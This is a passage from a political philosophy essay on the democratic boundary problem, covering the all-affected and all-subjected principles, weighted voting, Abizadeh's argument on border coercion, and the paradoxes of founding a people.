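Lagerspetz also questions whether Goodin's ideal can guide second-best arrangements at all. Suppose that a decision affects all of humanity, but a world vote is impossible. A national vote is not necessarily closer to the ideal than a town vote just because it includes more people, since whatever makes a world vote impractical or wrong may also be a reason against a national one. To know which electorate comes closer, one needs a measure of closeness. Utilitarians have one, at least in theory, because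 they can compare any two options by the well-being each produces. The all-affected principle provides no such measure, and it is only one moral requirement among several. People adopted the principle because they hoped it would help them decide where to draw boundaries. Lagerspetz complains that Goodin's version implies that ideally there would be none, and that it offers no help to the people who must draw them anyway.

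This is a serious problem for Goodin, although it doesn't make the ideal useless. The principle still implies that outsiders have a complaint when a state harms them without consulting them, and Goodin's remedies address that complaint. But the principle doesn't determine whether the electorate for a fishing quota should be a port, a country or all the countries around a sea.

### Whether affected people are owed a vote

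Anyone who uses the principle needs to say which interests count. Lagerspetz compares this with a familiar difficulty in John Stuart Mill's view that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. A religious man may feel real distress at the thought that his neighbours are having homosexual relationships. If his distress counts, he is an affected party and deserves a say in their private lives. If it does not, someone has to tell him what his real interests are, which people tend to resent. Lagerspetz adds that states create many interests, so one cannot first list everyone's interests and then draw state borders to fit them. A farmer, for example, has an interest in keeping a subsidy only because some government already pays it.

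Goodin has a better reply to the first of these points than his critics sometimes allow. If nearly everyone belongs to the electorate, disputes about interests will seldom change who belongs. A person qualifies with just one undisputed interest, such as having enough to eat, that some possible decision would affect. The dispute returns when anyone proposes a smaller electorate or pays compensation. The political theorist Mark Warren, in a chapter of the collection that Fung and Gray edited, would count only effects on people's ability to develop their capacities and to govern their own lives. On this view, someone who loses access to schooling has a claim, but someone who can't get into a popular film does not. This is reasonable, but it still relies on a theory of interests that others may reject.

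The second objection accepts that people are affected but denies that they should therefore vote. Miller points out that a candidate for a job may have more at stake in the appointment than anyone else, yet nobody thinks that candidates should join the selection committee. When firms bid for a government contract, their employees may have a lot to gain or lose, but they should not help choose the winner. In these cases a vote would bias a decision that ought to be impartial. Miller infers that one common argument for the principle is really about welfare. It relies on the fact that taking part often leads to better results for people, so it gives them no claim to take part when it does not. He also notes that adding a minority to an electorate may not improve the minority's position, and might harden the majority against it.

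A defender can answer that job candidates should have a say at a different point, by voting for the legislature that bans discrimination in hiring rather than on who gets a particular job. Goodin's own limits on democracy support this, since he thinks people's private lives and the internal running of businesses should not be open to a vote of everyone they affect. The answer works well for appointments, but it requires the defender to concede that being affected by a decision is not always enough to earn a vote on it. The defender then needs a further rule to identify when it is enough.

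Claudio López-Guerra, whom Miller quotes, argues that other groups can owe a person just treatment without owing her a part in their decisions. Lagerspetz similarly thinks that people seriously affected by a decision usually have a right to be heard, which can include a right to information, a consultation, an appeal or a lawsuit. Hospitals, universities and churches give such rights to people who depend on them, and few of those people expect an equal vote.

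But people who depend on someone else's sense of justice may not be treated justly. Men who opposed votes for women often said that husbands and fathers would protect women's interests. Goodin recalls that before the Reform Act of 1832 the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical British newspaper, expected the middle class to help workers win the vote once it had gained its own, but the middle class did not help. A right that a court can enforce against the government is much more secure than a promise of consideration, but outsiders usually have no part in appointing the judges or writing the law. López-Guerra is right that consideration differs from participation, but how far this counts against the all-affected principle depends on whether anyone can secure fair consideration for people who have no power over the decision.

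Saunders (2012) makes a more basic criticism in *Defining the demos*. In his view, democracy is about a people acting together, so only agents can belong to the demos, and many beings with interests are not agents. He would focus less on who decides and more on what any group is permitted to do. A person can run her own life, within certain limits, without consulting everyone her choices affect, and a people might do the same. Goodin's proposal to restrict a smaller electorate's powers is very similar, but he regards the restrictions as a substitute for votes that outsiders ought ideally to have, whereas Saunders thinks that a state within its proper limits owes outsiders no vote.

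The last objection is Whelan's, that choosing a demos also affects people, so the regress seems to begin again. Goodin's broad version has an advantage here because it entitles the same group to vote at every stage, which a narrower version cannot guarantee. The choice of a demos could affect almost anyone, so nearly everyone would be entitled to vote on it and on any earlier choice. In another passage that Lagerspetz quotes, Goodin extends the worldwide franchise to "any proposal or any proposal for proposals".

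But a majority of voters worldwide could well prefer to keep separate national electorates, contrary to what the principle requires. Goodin would then have to choose between respecting the vote and respecting the principle behind it. Arrhenius, who treats the principle as a standard of correctness, could simply say that the majority was mistaken.

### Weighing votes by stakes

So far everyone in the electorate has had one vote. But if people are entitled to vote because of their interests, it seems odd that someone with a great deal at stake should have no more say than someone with almost nothing at stake. For example, 10 villagers might want to stop a road scheme that 60 townspeople support. Each villager has a stake of 9 and each townsperson a stake of 1.

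| Group | People | Stake each | Equal votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 10 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| Townspeople | 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |

With equal votes, the town wins by 60 to 10. If each person's vote is weighted by her stake, the village wins by 90 to 60.

*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby 2020) argues that a believer in the all-affected principle should prefer the weighted result. Under its Independent Proportionality Criterion, a person's share of the voting power on a decision is her stake divided by the sum of everyone's stakes. The stakes here add up to 150, so each villager has 6 per cent of the power and each townsperson has two-thirds of 1 per cent. "Independent" means that a person's weight on one decision doesn't depend on her power over other decisions.

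They base it on personal autonomy, the idea that people should shape their own lives, or at least share in shaping them when a decision has to be collective. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different one of them, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, so each person loses on the issue she cares about most. With weighted votes, all three pass.

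The result depends on how the stakes are measured. If the villagers' stakes were 5 each, the town would win by 60 to 50. With these numbers, the village wins only if each villager has more than six times as much at stake as each townsperson. Whoever assesses the stakes could therefore decide the outcome before anyone votes. Goodin points out that asking people how much they have at stake would encourage them to exaggerate.

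Weighted voting also has the awkward consequence that, if everyone votes for her own interest, the side with the larger total stake always wins, so the vote gives the same answer as a utilitarian calculation. Suppose losing one's home counts as a stake of 9 and a slightly longer drive as a stake of 1. The village would outvote 60 drivers but lose to 91. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, reports that Arrhenius reached a related conclusion: if guardians voted on behalf of future people, some versions of the all-affected principle would lead to total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize the sum of well-being.

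Angell and Huseby reject this kind of result. They deny that autonomy should be maximized and say that equal moral worth rules out sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme cases. On their view, the villagers would keep their homes because of a right that no vote could override, however the votes were weighted.

Another worry about weighted votes is that they would favour the rich, as Lagerspetz shows they once did. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, voters once had between 1 and 100 votes depending on how much tax they paid. Prussia divided its voters into three classes by tax, and each class chose a third of the electors. The two richer classes, which made up 13 to 20 per cent of adult men, could therefore dominate politics. Defenders argued that public decisions had a greater effect on people with more property. Lagerspetz regards these systems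 as tools of class rule but thinks the reasoning was at least consistent. He concludes that if the all-affected principle allows unequal votes and democracy forbids them, democracy must rest on more than the protection of interests.

Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money is not the same as a large stake. A billionaire may lose millions on one of many investments and live as before, while a small group of poor people could lose a place their way of life depends on. Angell and Huseby also think that an increase in autonomy matters more to someone who has little of it. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence in total than some poor people, because the rich people would have more interests. This is a good answer to anyone who would measure stakes by tax bills, but a weaker one to Lagerspetz's point that citizens have equal votes because the laws are made in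 all their names, whether or not a given law affects them.

### Equal power, divided unequally

Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed a different rule in 2014, which Angell and Huseby call the Equal Quantum Criterion. Everyone in the world receives the same total amount of voting power and may divide it among the decisions that affect them. Someone who owns property in Australia and the United States could vote in both countries, but would cast a fraction of a vote in each. Goodin and Tanasoca think that giving people more votes for having more material interests would defeat the equality that democracy is supposed to provide.

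The road scheme shows how the two rules differ. Suppose each villager uses nine-tenths of her voting power to oppose the road, and each townsperson uses one-tenth to support it. The village wins by 9 to 6. Then suppose that a reservoir threatens the village just as badly, and the town supports the reservoir too. If the villagers split the same amount of power equally between the two votes, they have 4.5 votes in each against the town's 6, and they lose both. Under Angell and Huseby's rule, they would win both by 90 to 60. People who face several serious threats at once, who are often the people who most need protection, do badly under the equal-quantum rule.

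Angell and Huseby criticize the equal-quantum rule for making equal shares of power a goal in itself. Goodin and Tanasoca want each person to have the same power over the world, and a vote in a powerful country gives a person more of it. Angell and Huseby imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Each falls in love with an Australian and so acquires the same interest in Australia's border rules. The rule seems to require that Albert's vote in Australia count for less than Brita's, because France has more influence in the world than Sweden. Angell and Huseby think this unfair, since the border rules matter equally to both. They concede that their reading is somewhat speculative, because Goodin and Tanasoca do not explain how to measure a state's power.

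The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would measure stakes by a theory of social justice and give more weight to people who have less than they are due. Angell and Huseby object that these people may vote for policies that make them worse off. They also point out that citizens disagree about what justice requires, and the proposal would build one answer into the voting rules before anyone had voted on it.

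### Proximity and Goodin's later view

Goodin develops his earlier claim that territory stands in for interests in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the opening chapter of the first part of Fung and Gray's volume, *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). People who live close together tend to deal with each other more often, over a wider range of matters, more deeply and with greater certainty, so it makes sense for them to decide things jointly. Standing rules also save them the effort of negotiating each dispute anew. Goodin's example is Japan just before Commodore Perry's ships arrived in the 1850s. If what happened there had affected only people in Japan, a democratic Japan would have had no reason to give anyone else a vote.

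Few countries were ever so isolated. Goodin gives the example of the Vikings, who settled from Greenland to Asia Minor. He argues that trade, war and agricultural dumping now connect distant people so closely that the old reasons for voting with one's neighbours apply to them too. He concludes that people abroad should have a vote where these connections are frequent, deep and wide-ranging.

Goodin's practical proposal is milder than his 2007 conclusion. He wants to keep local and national governments and add a higher tier with limited powers, which would deal only with matters that lower tiers cannot or will not handle well. Everyone affected by those matters, across borders, would elect its representatives. In 2007 a person qualified for a vote if some possible decision might affect them, but in 2024 he calls it an empirical question how far a state's laws really affect people abroad. This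 need not bring back the old circle, because one can observe how two countries generally deal with each other without knowing how the next vote will go. But the size of the electorate now depends on how closely people's lives are connected, rather than on everything a government might conceivably do.

Goodin gives each voter in the higher tier one equal vote, for a reason that also applies to existing parliaments. Representatives decide many things, and a citizen with little at stake in one decision may have much more at stake in another. If the differences roughly balance out, people have similar stakes in the choice of a representative. Angell and Huseby's three voters show how this could work. Each loses when the proposals go to separate votes, but all three would support a candidate who promised the whole package, because each would gain much more from one proposal than she lost from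 the other two. This reasoning fails for a body with a single task, such as a water board, where some people always have more at stake. It also fails if no candidate offers the package and the same majority wins every time. Goodin concludes that the higher tier should control a wide range of matters, which may be hard to reconcile with keeping its powers limited.

Other contributors to the volume apply the principle to more than governments. Fung and Gray introduce it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a billionaire in Texas uses a giant gun to fire sulphur into the atmosphere and cool the planet. Some countries gain a milder climate and others suffer worse storms. Even if American voters approved the scheme, people in the countries it harmed would have no democratic way to object, and in the novel foreign governments send spies and soldiers. Applying the principle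 only to the decisions of states would leave out a project like this, or a private company's AI system that affects every country.

Fung and Gray also separate modest uses of the principle from ambitious ones. The modest use is as a warning that when a decision harms people who had no influence over it, someone should find out whether this is unjust. One can accept this and still agree with Miller and López-Guerra that the right response is often a fair hearing or a change of policy. More ambitious writers use the principle to design institutions, and Goodin, Warren and Gray go further and use it to justify democracy itself. The objections about hiring committees and fair treatment are strongest against this last use, because they suggest that something other than an interest in the outcome gives people a right to vote. Miller thinks that in most cases people have this right because they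 are subject to a government's power. Goodin would give people subject to a state's power a vote in his higher tier too, alongside those whom the state merely affects.

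## From 2008: a say for everyone subjected to power

The all-subjected principle attracts people who find a world electorate implausible. Every large state affects people on other continents, but it makes laws and runs prisons mainly for the people inside its borders. Dahl's 1989 rule, which Miller quotes, includes in the demos all adults subject to an association's binding decisions. This seems to include settled foreigners and exclude the rest of the world.

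In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), the political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued that giving a say to everyone subjected to a state's power means including foreigners for at least one kind of law, border controls. Border guards stand ready to use force against any foreigner who tries to cross without permission. If people should have a say in a state's power because it can use force on them, then foreigners should have a say in its border controls. Abizadeh concluded that no democratic state has the right to control its borders unilaterally.

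Many theorists had thought that democracy supported a people's right to control its borders. Liberals such as Joseph Carens attacked closed borders in the name of individual freedom, and their opponents replied that a self-governing people must be able to choose its own members. Michael Walzer wrote that admission and exclusion "suggest the deepest meaning of self-determination". Abizadeh answers these opponents from within democratic theory. He sets out what supporters of democracy have already committed themselves to, without defending democracy itself.

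### Coercion and independence

The argument begins with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who described an autonomous person as one who sets her own projects and is partly the author of her life. Raz thought she needs the mental capacity to form projects, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence, which she loses when someone subjects her to his will by coercion or manipulation.

Abizadeh holds that coercion always violates a person's independence, however many options she has left, because it subjects her to another person's will. Coercion also always removes some option, and it sometimes destroys her mental capacities. A rockfall and an armed guard can close the same mountain road, but only the guard puts the traveller in someone else's power. A slave whose kind master allows her many worthwhile choices still lacks autonomy because she is subject to his will.

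A state must therefore either stop coercing people or justify the coercion in a way that respects their autonomy. Abizadeh follows the philosopher Michael Blake in calling this the autonomy principle. Coercion can often be justified this way, since people could hardly pursue their projects without laws against assault. Liberals and democrats disagree about what the justification requires. A liberal asks whether the state could justify its laws to each person as free and equal, which a philosopher might work out without consulting anyone, while a democrat wants the people who live under the laws to take part in making them. An enlightened autocrat who issued perfectly just laws could satisfy the liberal but not the democrat.

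People may take part by electing representatives, but they must do so on free and equal terms. Abizadeh says majority voting alone is not enough where a permanent majority can impose laws on a permanent minority without giving reasons.

His case about borders then needs only two premises.

1. A state's coercive power is democratically legitimate only if the state justifies it, through participation, to everyone over whom it exercises that power.
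2. Border controls exercise coercive power over outsiders as well as members.

It follows that a state owes outsiders a say in its border controls. Nothing here depends on whether the controls affect anyone's interests.

Abizadeh argues that the second premise holds even for the majority of foreigners, who have never tried to enter the United States and may not want to, because a threat can subject people to coercion without changing what they do. On his definition, someone subjects a person to coercion when he announces that he will harm her if she acts in a certain way, and expects this to give her a reason not to. She must also believe that he means it and that the harm would make acting worse than holding back. The threat actually coerces her only if she then holds back, partly because of it. A law against murder, for example, threatens everyone but restrains very few people, and nobody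 thinks that only would-be murderers should vote on it.

By the same reasoning, the American border subjects a Zambian to coercion whether guards stop her, the risk of prison deters her, she slips across illegally, or she never thinks of going. The definition does not cover a Zambian who has never heard of the border, because a threat has to reach the person it is meant for. To include her, Abizadeh needs his other kind of coercion, the standing authority of guards to use force. She is subject to that authority even without knowing about it, as a contented prisoner is subject to the prison guards.

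### A demos without a boundary

The first premise refers to everyone under a state's power. A critic would limit it to citizens, on the grounds that democracy means a particular people governing itself. Abizadeh's unbounded demos thesis holds instead that the demos, in the democratic principle of legitimacy, means all persons and has no boundary in principle. He supports the thesis by arguing that the critic's view contradicts itself in two ways.

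One contradiction comes from Whelan's regress. The critic holds that only the will of the people makes power legitimate, yet accepts a boundary as legitimate even though the people could not have willed it.

Abizadeh calls the other contradiction the externality problem. (Economists use "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction.) A state that draws a civic boundary, the line between members and non-members, exercises power over people on both sides of it. Democratic theory requires a justification to all of them, but by drawing the line, the state excludes some of them from the group to which it accepts that it owes one.

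South Africa's government did this in 1976, when it declared the Transkei independent and took South African citizenship away from the people it assigned to the new state. Many of them lived and worked elsewhere in South Africa. The government could then say that, as foreigners, they had no claim to a vote there.

These people already lived under South African law, so the wrong is easy to see. It is harder to see when Canada does not grant citizenship to Zambians who have never left Zambia. Abizadeh answers that states use citizenship to decide whom to keep out, so non-members can be turned away at the airport. The externality problem is therefore most convincing where a state uses force to keep people out, and less convincing where it only denies citizenship to someone free to come and go.

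Abizadeh thinks both contradictions come from picturing the people as a body that exists before politics and whose will gives the state its authority. Without that picture, power is legitimate to the extent that the people under it justify it to one another as free equals, and theorists don't need to identify a people that came before politics. He grants that no global demos exists as an organized people aware of itself. Like Arrhenius, he offers a standard for judging existing electorates.

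The externality problem arises only for someone who already thinks that power needs a democratic justification to everyone subjected to it. A defender of bounded peoples can reject that premise and consistently hold that a state owes a vote to those who live under its whole body of law, and owes other people just treatment but not a vote. But she then has to explain why using force on a man at the frontier requires less justification than using it on him a mile inside, which is difficult if coercion is her own reason for giving anyone a vote.

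### Borders that everyone has a say in

Abizadeh does not call for a world state or open borders. People freely cross the border between Ontario and Manitoba, for example, under rules set by federal institutions that both provinces share. A closed border could also be legitimate if citizens and foreigners agreed to it together, or if an institution that represented both allowed one state to decide alone. The United Nations already recognizes that states control their own borders, but he does not count this as such a grant of authority, because the people subject to those borders did not have an equal part in it.

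He would not give everyone an equal say either. Foreigners with little reason to enter a country would have the weakest rights to take part, those who need to enter to have an adequate range of options would have much stronger ones, and citizens perhaps the strongest. One reader objected that this tacitly relies on the all-affected principle. Abizadeh replied that only coercion gives people a claim to a say, and that their stakes then determine how much of one they get. The institutions could be fairly modest. For example, the United States and Mexico might set up a joint body, or a state might let some foreigners take part in its decisions about entry.

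A state might still argue that self-determination gives it sole control over its border. Abizadeh answers that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of which group is the "self". Luque makes the same objection to arguments for secession. Abizadeh then examines five reasons for having separate states and asks whether each also supports a right to close the border.

Some people value separate states for preserving different ways of life. Abizadeh replies that this variety gives a person worthwhile options only if she can move between them. Others fear a world tyranny and want many states so that victims have somewhere to flee. He replies that this doesn't help the victims if every border is closed. This second reply proves less than he wants, since a state could admit everyone fleeing persecution and still turn away everyone else. A third argument is that people have more control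 over their lives in small units, but Abizadeh thinks that when the question is whom to live with, this argument comes back to people's wishes about their fellow citizens. He concedes that a vulnerable minority with its own state may sometimes need to close its border to avoid being overwhelmed by newcomers.

The remaining argument is that borders let people share a state with those they want to live with. To test it, he imagines five groups of equal size in a world of two states. A and B want to share a state only with each other. D and E also want to share a state only with each other. C wants to get away from A and B and join D and E. A, B and C are therefore happy for C to join D and E, but D and E are not.

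| First state | Second state | Groups with the company they want | Groups without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | D, E | D, E | A, B, C |
| A, B | C, D, E | A, B, C | D, E |

If D and E control their border, they will refuse C, and only two of the five groups will have the fellow citizens they want. If C can join them, three groups will. So anyone who justifies borders by people's wishes about their fellow citizens cannot consult only D and E. Abizadeh compares C to refugees such as the Jewish passengers of the *St. Louis*, whom Cuban and American authorities turned away as they fled the Nazis. He concludes that insiders may have some control over a border but not the power to close it.

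The majority for admitting C depends on two details. First, there is no room for a third state. If there were, C could live alone, and a simple count would favour keeping C out, since four of the five groups would be satisfied. Second, the majority includes A and B, who want to be rid of C. If they have been persecuting C, it is strange to count their hostility as a reason for D and E to open the border, but without them C loses two to one. What refugees stand to lose explains their claim better than any count of preferences. Still, the example shows that groups other than D and E had preferences about the border, which is enough to defeat the claim that a border concerns only the people inside it.

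### Coercion or prevention

Miller answered in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that preventing someone from doing something is different from coercing her, and need not undermine her autonomy. He uses "coercion" to mean forcing a person to do some particular thing. According to Mendoza's *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* (2020), Miller thinks that immigration controls only stop people from doing one very specific thing and leave their other options open. For example, an officer who keeps a man out of Canada does not tell him where to live instead. Miller accepts that border controls may restrict freedom, but denies that this gives anyone a democratic claim against the state that imposes them.

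His examples appear in Abizadeh's reply, *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010). In one, Jane tells Peter that she will have dinner with him anywhere except at one Thai restaurant. She has ruled out an option, but nobody would say that she has coerced him. In another, a landowner threatens to have trespassers shot on his remote Scottish island, though almost nobody wants to go there. In a third, a householder keeps out an obnoxious neighbour, with police help if necessary, and does not owe him a vote on the matter.

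Abizadeh points out that Jane has not threatened to use force. If she threatened to kill Peter or lock him up for going to the Thai restaurant, she would plainly be coercing him, even though he could still eat anywhere else in town. The landowner does threaten force, and in Abizadeh's view he coerces even people who have no interest in the island, just as the law against murder applies to people with no wish to kill.

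Abizadeh traces Miller's mistake to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that a general law does not coerce people who know about it and can avoid the penalty. Hayek had confused the threat with the punishment, since someone who obeys a law to stay out of prison is still under threat. Miller himself had made this criticism of Hayek in 1989, and Abizadeh quotes it against him.

The householder case turns out to help Abizadeh. A householder does not need the neighbour's consent to close the door each time, because Canada's criminal code already allows people to use force against trespassers. But in a democracy the neighbour had a part in making that code. If laws that merely prevent things needed no democratic justification, a parliament would need a mandate to tax people but not to forbid murder or trespass. Miller makes an exception for laws that leave people without an adequate range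 of options. Abizadeh thinks Miller's view would still exempt a vast part of the law from democratic justification, and it is hard to see how a democrat could accept that.

Abizadeh also qualified his 2008 claim that coercion always invades autonomy, saying in 2010 that it does so "presumptively". A law that people have democratically justified to one another might not subject any of them to someone else's will, even though it threatens all of them. Participation matters more on this account because it can remove the invasion of autonomy as well as justify it. Citizens who help make border law might then lose no independence because of it, while foreigners would.

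Miller argued again in a later book, *Strangers in Our Midst*, that immigration controls are not necessarily coercive. *Dangerous Daydreams* (2024), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, objects that defenders of such controls imagine them in a world where nobody resists. It cites the United States government's 2018 policy of forcibly taking migrant children from the adults they were travelling with, usually their parents. This does not prove that every possible border control is coercive, but deportation is a routine part of actual border control. An officer who puts a man on an aeroplane is making him do a particular thing, which is coercion even by Miller's definition.

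### A people before politics

Abizadeh (2012), in *On the Demos and Its Kin*, argues that the search for a fact that marks out a people before any state exists ends in ethnic nationalism. Someone who wants to keep the demos bounded might look for such a fact so that the people could decide about its own border without first asking outsiders. Founders might also hope to find one, since they often claim to act for a nation that existed before them.

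Traditional democratic theory derives legitimate power from a people that exists before politics, but it cannot determine who belongs to that people. Democrats who need an answer must look outside the theory. They usually choose a shared culture, and so become cultural nationalists, who think that power is legitimate when it expresses a nation's culture. But nobody can determine a culture's boundaries without politics either. At the time of the Revolution, much of the population of France spoke Breton, Occitan or some other language, and they later learned French largely through state schools and military service. Nationalists who insist on a boundary older than the state must base it on something that politics did not make, and descent is the obvious candidate. Abizadeh calls this the "collapse of demos into nation into ethnos", and thinks that democrats can fully avoid it only by accepting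 that the demos is in principle unbounded.

The argument works against anyone who thinks that peoples existed before politics. It is weaker against someone who admits that states made their peoples, often brutally, but says that those who have lived under common laws for generations now form a demos. Abizadeh could reply that a state which made its people by force still owes a justification to those it left out, but that reply relies on his argument about coercion. Most defenders of bounded peoples now appeal less to the origins of peoples than to how membership supports solidarity and political equality.

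### Crimes without borders

The argument so far gives foreigners a claim to a say only in a state's border controls, not in its other laws. Goodin tried to extend the claim in a 2016 article, *Enfranchising All Subjected, Worldwide*. Its main evidence, as Miller reports it, is that states now make it a crime to engage in terrorism or drug trafficking anywhere in the world, and sometimes act to enforce such laws abroad. A trafficker who has never visited the United States may be breaking American law. Goodin warned that anyone who hoped to use the all-subjected principle to keep the franchise within its usual limits would "be sorely disappointed".

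Abizadeh mentioned two such laws in 2008: the American Helms–Burton Act of 1996, which threatens foreign companies that trade with Cuba, and a Belgian law of 1993 that gave Belgium's courts authority over atrocities committed abroad by and against foreigners. He thought states had to justify these laws to outsiders too, but considered such laws rare. They may become more common. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, observes that few international lawyers dispute that states have broad authority to extend their laws globally.

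Miller replies that these laws subject foreigners only formally. He suggests that few people outside the United States will have known, before reading Goodin, that they could face American charges for things they might hypothetically do. In his view, subjection gives a person a claim to a vote when it shapes her life, by opening up and protecting some options and closing off others. He adds that states should mostly stop making laws with such a wide reach and rely on agreements with other governments to control crime across borders. In terms of his three variables, Miller would narrow the domain of the laws to fit the constituency instead of enlarging the constituency, as Goodin would.

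This answer is sensible for a Norwegian teacher who has never thought about American drug law, but less convincing for the owner of a Spanish hotel chain who has to choose between Cuba and the American market. It may also include more people than Miller wants. American border law shapes the life of a Mexican man whose wife lives in Texas more than most Mexican laws do, so he seems to qualify if the test is whether the law shapes a person's life.

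Some theorists, including Miller and Song, think that only pervasive and frequent coercion earns a vote, which would limit it to long-term members. Others, including Abizadeh, think that narrower coercion can be enough for a say on the matter in question. Miglino (2021), in *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem*, tries to settle such cases with criteria that both sides already use: how important the restricted part of life is, how long the restriction lasts, and how many such laws a person lives under. Traffic rules last for years but rarely matter to anyone's plans. A tourist in a country that punishes smoking with ten years in prison loses the option to smoke, but only until they leave. Neither restriction would give people a claim to a vote.

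Miglino thinks that being subject to more laws can strengthen a person's claim to a say, but that a single law can be enough if it is important and lasting. He thinks migration laws are both, and he concludes that would-be migrants, and so in effect everyone in the world, should have a part in making each country's migration policy. Miller objects that a migrant turned away from one country can try another. Miglino answers, like Abizadeh, that having other options is not enough without independence.

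But the tourist loses independence too, since the police could lock him up for lighting a cigarette. Miglino leaves him out because the loss is short and makes little difference to his life. Most foreign borders arguably make just as little difference to most people's lives. A Canadian who will never want to live in Bhutan is subject to Bhutan's border for life, but it affects her plans no more than the smoking ban affects his. The criteria make a good case for including people who want or need to migrate, but a much weaker one for including everyone.

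### Who a law applies to

Critics have also broadened Goodin's point, arguing that every domestic law may subject everyone in the world, because it threatens anyone who might enter the country and break it. The all-subjected principle would then give the whole world a vote on all of a country's laws, and the critics reject the principle because they find this result absurd. Inoue (2024) calls this the scope objection in *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle*.

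Before 2008, a reader had put a case of this kind to Abizadeh, asking whether Nigeria's law criminalizing gay sex coerces an American who has no interest in going there. Abizadeh replied that the law does not address the American at all. He developed this reply in a later paper on the logical structure of coercive laws, *The Scope of the All-Subjected Principle*. A law that a state limits to its own territory can be understood in two ways.

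- On the wide-scope reading, the law requires everyone in the world not to be in Nigeria and have gay sex there.
- On the narrow-scope reading, if a person is in Nigeria, the law requires that person not to have gay sex.

If N stands for being in Nigeria, S for having gay sex, and O for "the law requires that", the wide reading is "O(if N, then not S)" and the narrow reading is "if N, then O(not S)". The condition is inside the requirement on the wide reading and outside it on the narrow one. So on the wide reading the American is already under a requirement, which he meets by staying at home, while on the narrow reading he is under none until he arrives in Nigeria.

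As Inoue explains, Abizadeh adopts the narrow reading for laws limited to a jurisdiction. But a rule against entering without permission is meant for people who are still outside, and laws against terrorism anywhere in the world also have no territorial condition. So foreigners would get a say on borders and on worldwide criminal laws, but not on income tax or speed limits. One state would then need different electorates for different kinds of law, which partly revives Whelan's complaint about the all-affected principle.

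Inoue accepts the conclusion about borders but finds the narrow reading an implausible way to reach it. He proposes that a person should qualify if she is subject to a law on either the narrow reading or a restricted version of the wide one. There is some reason to want more than the narrow reading, since a gay man in Chicago who turns down a job in Lagos because of the law has changed his plans in response to a threat, even though the law does not yet require anything of him on that reading.

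The narrow reading also seems to make the franchise depend on how lawyers draft a statute. Instead of forbidding foreigners to enter without a permit, a parliament could make it a crime to be in the country without one. The new law would apply only to people already inside, so foreigners abroad would lose their say even though the border worked exactly as before. Abizadeh can answer with his point about authorized force, since guards and fences still stop people from outside however the parliament words the offence. But he is then relying on the use of force and no longer on the structure of the law.

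### Legally bound or coerced

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "subjected", which can refer to a legal duty or to exposure to force. Andrić (2020) defines the first version of the principle as the view that a person should be entitled to take part in a decision if and only if it legally binds her. The second version gives the same entitlement to people whom the state can coerce. The two versions can include different people, but both include ordinary residents, because the state imposes legal duties on them and punishes them if they disobey.

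| Person | Legally bound? | Exposed to force? |
|---|---|---|
| Settled resident, citizen or foreign | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign diplomat with immunity | Yes | Mostly not |
| Foreigner under a worldwide criminal law the state cannot enforce | Yes, by that state's law | No |
| Foreigner who wants to cross the border | Disputed | Yes |
| Foreigner whom a secret order allows agents to seize | No | Yes |

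A diplomat must respect local law, but the police cannot arrest him, so he has a claim to a vote on the legal reading and little or none on the coercion reading. The last row adapts Abizadeh's point that secret orders expose people to force just as published laws do. A secret order gives its target no rule to follow, so the legal reading would exclude one of the people with most to fear from the state. Either reading would also take the vote from many expatriates, who live beyond the reach of their home country's police and under few of its laws.

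Another drawback of the legal reading is that a state can bind people, at least according to its own courts, just by passing a law. A parliament that declared its criminal code valid on every continent would owe everyone in the world a vote, even if it could not arrest anyone abroad. The coercion reading avoids this problem because it depends on what officials can actually do. But it also makes the demos depend on military strength, since a state that can use force far abroad would owe a vote to many more people than a weak state would. That may be right if the purpose of the vote is to protect people from power.

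Neither reading covers everyone who seems to deserve a say. Miller gives the example of a residents' association that wants to plant trees and repaint buildings. He thinks anyone who lives there should be able to join in the decision, although the association neither binds nor coerces the residents. He concedes that the reason seems to be that the decision affects them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties with even what they consider the most credible account of being subject to the law. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle, which they think must supplement it anyway.

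Their suggestion would explain why harsh and lasting coercion gives people a stronger claim than a speed limit does, since it damages their interests more. The slave with the kind master is a harder case, because her interests may be well served in every other way. A supporter could count independence itself among her interests. Subjection would then be an especially serious way of being affected, and Abizadeh's objection to subjection would still hold within the broader principle.

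## 2007 to 2011: whether including everyone solves the problem of founding

Foreigners at a border and fishing crews who lose their catch have a complaint against an existing government, but founders have no government yet. Long before Whelan, some writers had asked who could authorise what founders do.

### The lawgiver and the signers

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that only the people can make law, but he doubted that people with no experience of good laws could write them. He therefore imagined a lawgiver, an exceptionally wise person who drafts a constitution but has no power to enact it. The people must approve the draft in a free vote, but they will only appreciate it after living under it. "The effect would have to become the cause", Rousseau wrote, in a passage quoted by the political scientist Agné (2008) in *We the People and the Others*. The lawgiver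 gets around this by telling the people that the laws come from the gods. Rousseau added that many Greek cities had asked foreigners to write their laws.

The American Declaration of Independence raises a similar difficulty. Its signers wrote in 1776 "in the Name, and by Authority of the good People of these Colonies". In a 1976 lecture, the French philosopher Jacques Derrida asked how that people could have authorised anyone. Before the Declaration there were British subjects in thirteen colonies, and the signers took their authority from an independent American people that existed only because they signed.

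Derrida makes the signers sound more alone than they were. Colonial assemblies, and the congresses that replaced them, had chosen the delegates and told most of them how to vote. New York's delegates abstained on independence on 2 July because their instructions did not allow them to support it. The signers therefore had a mandate, but it came from electorates defined by colonial law, and nobody had shown that those were the right electorates.

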